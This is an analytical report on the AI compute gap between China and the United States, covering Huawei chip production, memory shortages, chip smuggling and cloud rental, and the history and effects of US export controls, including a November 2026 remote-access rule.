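In this model, a laboratory with equally good researchers but a quarter of the leader's compute makes progress 54% as fast. It would need about three times as much research labour to match the leader's pace. AI systems now do some of that labour and also need chips, so a shortage of compute could slow it more than the formula implies. The exponents are one modeller's estimate, and the formula describes discovery rather than copying. If the leader publishes a successful method or somebody leaks it, a rival can skip most of the failed experiments that led to it.

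Anthropic's spending suggests it still values compute very highly. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic would have little reason to spend this much if it could rely on better methods alone.

Part of that money pays for answering customers' questions, and copying a model doesn't reduce this cost. A distilled model can be smaller and cheaper to run than its teacher, but a downloaded copy needs as much compute per answer as the original. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate that Tao cites. Chinese developers have worked hard to make each answer cheaper with designs like Kimi K2's, but they publish many of them, so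 American companies can use them too.

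## How large the compute gap is and how much of it software can close

Better software can make up for only a small part of China's chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei's customers also get less useful work out of each chip, the gap in useful work might be about 45-fold, and perfect software would reduce it to 28-fold. The gap between China and the United States is smaller, roughly five- to tenfold, because Chinese companies import, rent and smuggle American chips.

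### How Epoch AI made its estimate

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, September 2026) puts Huawei's 2026 output at an estimated 1.5 million AI chips, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly six million. Huawei's flagship chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia in both chip speed and total output until 2030.

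Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production mainly from its memory supply because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what Huawei lacks most. Chinese firms bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of foreign HBM shortly before American export controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes, and its figures imply that production up to the end of 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes. The rest would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's previous flagship, if a fifth of the chips failed during packaging. Memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000 chips.

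Adding the other kinds of memory gives this mix for 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |

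The last column adds up to 870,000, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Chips with foreign memory make up about 40% of the column's total, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The amount of smuggled memory is the least certain number. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The chip total is better supported because it matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei would produce only 6% as much compute as Nvidia, a 17-fold gap.

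Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still put its output at only 4% of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put Chinese production at 1–2% of American production. The Hudson Institute quotes the figures behind that estimate, which are the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The upper figure for Huawei is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate, so outside estimates of Huawei's output differ considerably, though they all show a very large gap.

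### Lithography, yield and memory

Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. This is slower, more expensive and more error-prone. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past a 5-nanometre-class process before 2030. These numbers are labels for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors. SMIC's next process should fit about 20% more transistors into the same area. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, aims to produce 1.6-nanometre-class chips by 2028 and should keep its roughly twofold advantage in density.

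Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, it is

yield = *e*^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those work, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would. By the same formula, 18% of dies the size of those in the 910C would work, and 35% of the smaller ones in the 950. The 70% is an assumption, but it shows how much Huawei could gain by shrinking its dies.

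Memory is the tightest limit for now. Epoch AI also calculated how far Huawei would trail if it used only Chinese HBM:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Gap in output | About 200× | About 100× |

The memory gap shrinks quickly because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is projected to raise HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia's chips improve so much over the same period that the total gap only halves. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion, Epoch AI estimates that its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

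### Larger chips, stacked chips and bigger systems

Huawei can't make its transistors much smaller, so its roadmap relies on putting more silicon into each chip and connecting more chips:

| Chip | Planned date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | Systems of up to 8,192 chips |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | Systems of up to 15,488 chips |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | Probably SMIC's next process, and much faster memory |
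| Ascend 980 | 2029 | Specifications not yet published |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | First Ascend with stacked logic dies |

Huawei originally planned to double performance in each of the next two generations. The faster plan it presented in September 2026 aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, partly by designing the chips for less precise arithmetic, which many AI models can tolerate. Huawei also brought forward the training version of the 960 by three quarters, to early 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Larger packages make this possible, but they are harder to assemble, and one faulty part can ruin more good silicon. On the older schedule, the 970 would approach the speed of Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200 came out.

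Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its 2026 phone chip already uses this for some of its circuits. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre and either 41% less power or a 13% higher clock speed. An AI chip is much harder to stack because it is larger and hotter. In Epoch AI's yield example, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work, compared with about 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028, two years before the first stacked Ascend.

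According to IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's chairman Xu Zhijun acknowledged that a single Ascend chip could not match Nvidia's chips, but said the company's SuperPoDs, its largest linked systems, were the most powerful in the world. The new SuperPoD connects 64 chips per rack, 16 racks per pod and eight pods, for a total of 8,192 chips. On paper, it equals about 4,100 H100s, or roughly 23 of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks.

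In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei advertises a similar speed per chip, but this is only how fast a chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested. Mixture-of-experts models could suit Huawei's SuperPoD well, because each chip can hold a few of the model's parts and exchange many very small messages with the others. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works. A bigger system can reduce the time chips spend waiting, but it doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

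### What perfect software would change

Three ratios determine the gap in useful compute:

gap in useful compute = ratio of chips × ratio of power per chip × ratio of utilisation

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its flagship has about seven times the computing power of Huawei's. Suppose Nvidia's customers also achieve 1.6 times the utilisation, for example 40% of a chip's theoretical speed instead of 25%. The gap in usable computing power is then 4 × 7 × 1.6, or about 45 times. If Huawei's software became as good as Nvidia's, utilisation would be equal and the gap would fall to 28 times.

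In this example, perfect software gives Huawei's customers 60% more useful compute from the same chips. That would be very valuable to them, but it closes little of the gap. Huawei would have to double its useful output about five and a half times to match Nvidia, and perfect software would provide about two thirds of one doubling.

The result of 28 is slightly higher than Epoch AI's 25 because it multiplies rounded figures and relies on Epoch AI's 4-bit comparison of two flagship chips. Epoch AI's total uses 8-bit arithmetic and covers all the AI chips the two companies are likely to make. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s in computing power, or 3.9 H100s per chip, while Huawei's chips average 0.59. The average Nvidia chip is therefore 6.6 times as powerful as the average Huawei chip, and the total gap is 26 times, which Epoch AI rounds to 25.

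The 1.6 is only an illustration. The closest thing to a measurement is for the older 910C, which DeepSeek's researchers found to perform 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On paper it should reach 76%, according to calculations from Huawei's disclosures in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Dividing 0.76 by 0.60 gives a utilisation ratio of about 1.3, which would make the total gap about 35 instead of 45. But this is one result from unusually skilled engineers, and it probably comes from running models rather than training them. The ratio could be far higher in a large training run, which DeepSeek reportedly couldn't complete on Ascend.

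Software can also make a much bigger difference than 1.6-fold. SemiAnalysis tested the same kind of Nvidia rack with two serving programs and got 1,920 tokens per second per chip from one and 9,228 from the other. If Huawei's software were five times worse than Nvidia's, the total gap would be 140-fold. Better software could narrow it to 28-fold, which is the gap due to hardware alone.

Huawei could narrow the gap below a factor of 28 only by using its chips more efficiently than Nvidia's customers use theirs. Even if Ascend chips somehow reached 100% of their theoretical speed while Nvidia's stayed at 40%, the gap would still be a factor of about 11. Nvidia's customers will probably become more efficient too.

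The ratio per chip also depends on the work. The 950DT computes a seventh as fast as the B300 but moves data half as fast, so Huawei's disadvantage is much smaller when a model is generating answers. For that work, the two chips may perform about equally for the price. However, only about a fifth of Huawei's chips in 2026 are 950DTs, and the more common 950PR moves data a fifth as fast as the B300.

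### From two companies to two countries

One year's output of Huawei and Nvidia is a poor measure of the compute China and the United States can use, because both countries also have chips from earlier years and from other makers. Google alone has about five million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, almost four million of them in its own TPUs. Chinese companies also use many American chips.

By roughly the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The main American cloud companies held about 16 million of them, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's sources one by one:

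| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the Chinese-made H100-equivalents. About ten smaller makers supplied the rest, mostly with weak chips. Alibaba, for example, had sold 470,000 chips, equivalent to only about 70,000 H100s.

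A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need, and also got about 2.8 million. He warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. His method involved a lot of guesswork, so the agreement is encouraging but doesn't justify a range much narrower than ChinaTalk's.

American cloud companies owned about nine times as much compute as the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. If Chinese companies rented another million, all from those American companies, they could use 2.8 million and the American companies 15 million, a ratio of a little over five. Some rented chips belong to companies from other countries, so the true ratio is probably slightly higher.

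The gap seems to have widened since then. The Institute for Progress projected that China would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million a year later (reported in 정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026 and the American share stayed at 80%, the United States would end the year with about ten times as much as China. This estimate is very rough because it combines sources that use different methods. ServerNews reported that the Institute for Progress put the American advantage for training alone at about 16-fold.

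Official Chinese figures are inconclusive. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes a national total of 788 exaflops in June 2025, which would equal about 800,000 H100s. It also quotes a forecast by the research firm IDC of 2,782 exaflops by 2028, equal to 2.8 million H100s, which is far below what the Institute for Progress expected China to have a year earlier. The official count presumably leaves out chips rented abroad and may miss smuggled ones.

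Satellite images allow a more direct check of individual sites. Cottier and Bye used them to count the rooftop cooling units at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimate how much power its servers could use. After working out which Ascend chips Huawei could have installed there, they estimated the site's compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. Concentration matters because a very large model is easier to train at one site than across many small ones.

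### Chips that China rents or smuggles

The advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms (quoted in Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from*). The Institute for Progress put the share at 24%, and ChinaTalk's figures imply 36%. These estimates are fairly close, but they may all be wrong, since cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount rented to between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The upper figure assumes that Chinese companies rent almost all the compute that American laboratories don't.

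Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of delays in sending data between countries. During training, the chips exchange most of their data with others in the same building, so the distance to China matters little. People in the data-centre industry told the magazine Caijing that many Chinese companies train their models abroad and run them at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, 2026). Rented chips may therefore matter more to China's best models than their share of the total suggests. New American rules restricted this supply in November 2026.

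Estimates of smuggling vary widely too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, so the lower end is fairly well supported. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes some of the routes, including university purchases and shipments through South-East Asia.

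*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. SemiAnalysis, where all three work, measures chips by the electricity they need. An H100 and its share of the server use very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, and a newer B200 or B300 uses about two, so 1.5 gigawatts would be between one and two million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips.

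Much of the public evidence of chip smuggling comes from trade records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* points out that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. China also reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. This is weaker evidence of smuggling than the ratio suggests, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next. The trade figures also include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

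Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues found that servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is too expensive for ordinary servers. They count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. If all of it were $400,000 servers with eight B200 or B300 chips each, China would have received about 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 for earlier years gives 1.2 million. The Institute for Progress's 22% share implies about one million. A total of around a million seems reasonable, though it could easily be off by half.

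### How the gap could close sooner

China already has much of what it would need to use more chips. Its data centres have over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). These figures include ordinary data centres, but a gap of just over twofold is far smaller than the gap in chips. China is also adding electricity so quickly that Yew and Wen (2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*) think it could help narrow the AI gap. Money is also available, with a $295 billion plan for a national computing network that would use mostly Chinese chips (Udinmwen, 2026, *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*).

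The supply of logic dies may not limit Huawei's output for long either. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. Huawei is also building its own factories. If Chinese companies solved the memory shortage, Huawei could increase its output quickly.

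Epoch AI considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, up from 880,000 in 2026. That is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If a shortage of electricity, memory or money kept Nvidia's output from growing after 2028, the gap in annual output would fall to about sevenfold. Better Chinese software and growing output from Huawei's domestic competitors could narrow it further.

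This case depends on Nvidia making no progress for two years, which seems unlikely. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. To close a 25-fold gap by 2030, Huawei's annual growth multiple would have to be 2.2 times Nvidia's for four years. Stacking might help later, and Huawei can still buy many of the machines it needs for that. But the first stacked Ascend isn't due until 2030, and stacking alone doesn't solve the memory shortage.

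American chips could raise China's total compute faster than Huawei can. The Institute for Progress forecast that China would have 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, assuming that renting and smuggling continued as before. Even then, China's total would grow only 1.9-fold in a year, well below the recent world rate. A political deal that allowed large sales of American chips could speed up that growth. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats such a deal as one of two main directions for American policy, with strict enforcement as the other.

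Several developments would be good evidence that the gap is closing faster than Epoch AI expects:

| Development | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| China solves the memory shortage | Teardowns of mass-produced Ascend chips find Chinese HBM, and CXMT uses well over 55,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2027 |
| Huawei's chips catch up | The Ascend 960 ships in large numbers in early 2027, or a stacked Ascend arrives before 2030 |
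| Large systems work efficiently | Outsiders measure high utilisation across all 8,192 chips in a SuperPoD |
| Chips become plentiful in China | SMIC has spare capacity, and Chinese companies choose Ascend when they could have Nvidia |
| China builds leading training sites | Satellite images show a site in China with about as much compute as the largest American one |

In late 2026 most of the available signs pointed to a shortage of Chinese AI chips. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek had to wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026), a second-hand summary, puts supply from all Chinese chip companies at 3.5 million chips in 2026 and demand at more than five million. The Ascend 960 will be one of the first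 tests of whether supply can catch up. Huawei has moved its launch forward but still needs enough memory to make the chip in large numbers.

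## What export controls can and cannot slow

American export law covers the physical layers of the AI stack but barely restricts open software. Anyone may publish code that Huawei can use, but a company needs a licence to send China advanced chips or the machines that make them. Since 19 November 2026, it also needs one to supply a foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies more compute than about 760 H100s provide. That rule could reduce the compute China was expected to have at the end of 2027 by up to a third, though in its first two weeks it led mostly to warnings and suspended deliveries.

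### Why open code is outside the rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most American export controls through the Export Administration Regulations. Published software is "not subject to" these regulations, according to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, so nobody needs a licence to send it anywhere. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology counts as published once someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is putting it in a public library, handing it out at an open conference or submitting it to a journal for publication.

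PyTorch, vLLM and the Linux kernel all qualify, and open weights presumably do too. CUDA probably doesn't, because Nvidia's licence restricts what people may redistribute, even though anyone can download it.

The exemption excludes some published encryption software unless its source code meets extra conditions. For non-standard encryption, developers may have to email the code's web address to the Bureau and the National Security Agency, though the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* describes such code as rare in open-source projects. The exemption also excludes files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun. The government added that exception in 2020, so it can narrow the exemption without a new law. A similar exception for AI frameworks would provoke objections on free-speech grounds, and it couldn't retrieve the copies that China already has.

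The exemption also covers only what people publish. An American engineer can post a new kernel for Ascend chips on GitHub, where Huawei can download it, but would probably need a licence to email it privately to Huawei, which is on the Entity List. Sanctions separately restrict dealings with particular people and organisations, even when the code itself is free. Gooding (2025), in *Linux Foundation Warns Open Source Developers*, reported the foundation's advice that compliance is mandatory. Russian developers lost their posts in the Linux kernel project for this kind of reason, though they could still use the code.

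The rules for hardware reach much further, even to foreign products. A foreign product bound for China usually falls outside them if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. Certain chipmaking machines get no such allowance, so a single American chip inside one is enough to bring it under the rules. Exports from some allies are exempt from this stricter rule, including those from the Netherlands, which has its own controls on ASML.

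| Layer | Does sending it to China require an American licence? |
|---|---|
| Open-source software and open weights | No |
| Closed weights | No control specific to them |
| Advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory | Yes |
| Advanced chipmaking machines | Yes, including many made abroad |
| Use of chips in foreign data centres | Above a size limit, since November 2026 |
| Work by Americans at advanced Chinese chip factories | Yes |

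### RISC-V

RISC-V is a harder case because it is an open standard for hardware. It defines the instructions that a processor can execute, as IBM's architecture did for System/360. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010, and anyone may design a chip that follows it without paying a fee. RISC-V appeals to Chinese companies because the owners of other architectures can refuse to deal with them. For example, the British company Arm suspended business with Huawei for several months in 2019 because some of Arm's designs contained American technology.

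The foundation that maintains RISC-V moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after its members had worried that American trade policy might disrupt their work. In 2023 several members of Congress from both parties urged the government to restrict American cooperation with China on RISC-V, and one proposal would have required Americans to get a licence for such work. The Commerce Department replied in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies that work on the standard.

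RISC-V is outside US export regulations because its developers publish it. RISC-V International's Swiss address matters less than it seems, since US technology stays under American rules wherever it goes, and American engineers must obey American law even in meetings run by a foreign organisation. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* lists published specifications and published hardware designs among the items that need no licence, and the regulations separately exempt information for standards-related activity. The foundation adds that ending the exemption for published material would be "a major shift in existing policy". The foundation has an obvious interest in this reading, but the text of the regulations supports it.

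American engineers are helping to improve a standard that Chinese companies want to use to escape American control, as supporters of a restriction can fairly say. But those companies already have the specification. If Americans had to withdraw from joint work, Chinese engineers could continue from the published version and add their own extensions, in effect forking the standard. American companies would then have less say in how a large part of the industry designs its processors.

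The effect on the compute lead would be small either way. An AI chip gets most of its speed from its matrix units, memory and manufacturing process, and RISC-V supplies none of these. Anyone can copy the design freely, but a Chinese designer also has to find a factory, and the government can stop a factory from making the chip. A foreign chipmaker such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without approval is meant for data centres, and therefore needs a licence, unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule removed some of the ways to show this.

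### Four years of changing controls

The United States has changed course on chips about a dozen times since October 2022:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and many chipmaking tools going to China | Tighter |
| November 2023 | More chips covered, and Chinese-owned companies need licences wherever they are | Tighter |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools covered | Tighter |
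| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales may resume | Looser |
| September 2025 | Limits on blacklisted companies extended to affiliates they own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended until 9 November 2026 | Looser |
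| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies still applies | Clarification |
| November 2026 | Large-scale remote use covered | Tighter |

Some of these changes were smaller than they look. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the affiliates rule for a year instead of repealing it. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse a licence, but exporters still had to apply. According to Baker McKenzie, they had to certify that enough chips were available in the United States, and the chips had to pass tests by an American third party. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that the May 2026 guidance restated a requirement from 2023.

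This history is a poor natural experiment. The rules rarely stayed the same long enough to show their full effect, and Chinese companies often stockpiled before a change. There is also no record of how China would have fared without controls. Demand for AI chips grew rapidly over the same four years, which would have drawn money into Chinese chipmaking anyway.

The first controls also had a gap because they covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China for about a year, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. China's progress in 2023 and 2024 thus partly reflects access to chips that the 2022 controls did not cover, which makes it harder to judge the controls by that progress.

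The memory controls of December 2024 give the clearest evidence, because Huawei now has to plan its chips around a shortage of HBM. But the effect took well over a year to show, because Chinese companies had stockpiled memory before the deadline.

The controls on finished chips had more mixed results. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He was arguing against the controls, but Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, gives a similar estimate of 55% for 2025, according to Kok and colleagues. Chinese chipmakers gained customers. Chinese companies also turned to foreign data centres, where they could still use Nvidia's best chips.

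### The November 2026 rule

Renting was legal because the Bureau had long treated computing power as a service. It decided in 2009 that cloud computing was outside its regulations and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian company could not send restricted Nvidia chips to Shanghai, but it could let a customer there use them over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule would have partly limited this. It required certain buyers in allied countries to promise not to pass chips on to other countries, even by renting them out, according to JD Supra.

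The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before supplying advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau still doesn't license the renting of computing power itself, but if a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if somebody else imported the chips.

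Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or between four and five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 19 months to train a model the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. A Chinese developer couldn't get round this by renting 760 chips in each of several connected data centres, because the rule counts sites that share work as a single system. It could use unconnected sites to answer customers' questions, but Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad and would need some 1,300 such sites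 to keep them all.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. Other governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

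The rule leaves room for Chinese companies in several ways. The Bureau will review applications case by case, so it could approve many of them. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products that people see online. This will help ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A regulator may also struggle to tell from outside whether a chip is ranking videos or training a language model. The rule covers only foreign data centres, and Nanos and colleagues noted in December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

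By contrast, the government loosened controls on trained models. Its November rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on some closed weights. Nobody had enforced those controls, so little changed in practice. But trained models, the most easily copied layer of the stack, now have no export control of their own, and American developers have to rely mainly on their own security to protect them.

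Who drafted the rule may explain why the policy changed so sharply within a year. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although the Bureau of Industry and Security issued it. The Bureau had relaxed the policy on H200s only ten months earlier.

### The first weeks

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of the company's models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. However, ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending had risen 60% in the latest quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion).

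Suppliers and banks reacted quickly. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. At $400,000 per eight-B200 server, the loan would have bought almost 30 times as much compute as the threshold allows. Nanos and colleagues add that some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

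None of this measures how much compute China has lost. Existing data centres could go on serving Chinese customers until February, and some may get licences. A company that warns investors about a new rule also gives itself an excuse for disappointing results, even if the warning is sincere. And a chip shortage takes months to affect a finished model.

Nvidia had other reasons to be cautious. Huang resigned in November and returned on the 23rd, amid American concern about chips reaching China, and the board set up a committee to oversee compliance with export controls. The halt in deliveries went beyond what the rule required, since suppliers could have applied for licences. Shipments may resume once Nvidia's lawyers work out which customers are safe.

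A forecast made before the rule gives a rough upper limit for its effect. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented in foreign data centres. If they lost all the rented chips and replaced none, they would have six million. The American lead, measured as a ratio, would then be almost one and a half times as large as without the rule, or more if American companies took over the chips.

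Even in that extreme case, China would have more compute than the 4.6 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026. Its developers could still train better models than they can now, though the ratio would move further against them. Some companies would lose more than others. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed because they had invested early in data centres in China. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax might have to rent compute from those rivals.

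### Does denial build the rival's stack?

For years Huang was one of the most vocal advocates in Washington of selling chips to China. Howard Lutnick made a similar case as Commerce Secretary in July 2025, when he said that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. Their argument goes like this:

1. Most Chinese developers would choose Nvidia's chips if they could buy them.
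2. When they can't, they buy from Huawei and other Chinese companies.
3. Those companies use the money to improve their chips, and the new customers find faults and write software for them.
4. Chinese chips eventually become good enough to keep these customers and compete with Nvidia in other countries.

So the United States gives up sales now and gets a stronger competitor later.

Supporters of denial include John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have also argued for strict controls. The case for denial is shorter:

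1. Chinese companies are short of compute, so every advanced chip they buy makes them more capable at once.
2. Beijing will pay for a domestic stack whether or not Nvidia sells to China.
3. Chinese factories can't make enough chips for the customers they already have, so extra customers would add little to their output.

If all three are true, selling chips strengthens China's AI companies without slowing its chipmakers much. Both camps have commercial interests. Nvidia earns money from the sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and with other buyers for Nvidia's chips.

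Chinese purchasing supports the first premise of both Huang's and Moolenaar's arguments. Nvidia still had about half the Chinese market in 2025, after three years of controls and official encouragement to buy domestic chips. DeepSeek reportedly returned to Nvidia for training after trying Ascend. These companies want Nvidia's chips because the chips make them more productive, so Huang expects them to keep buying. Moolenaar opposes the sales because of that same gain in productivity.

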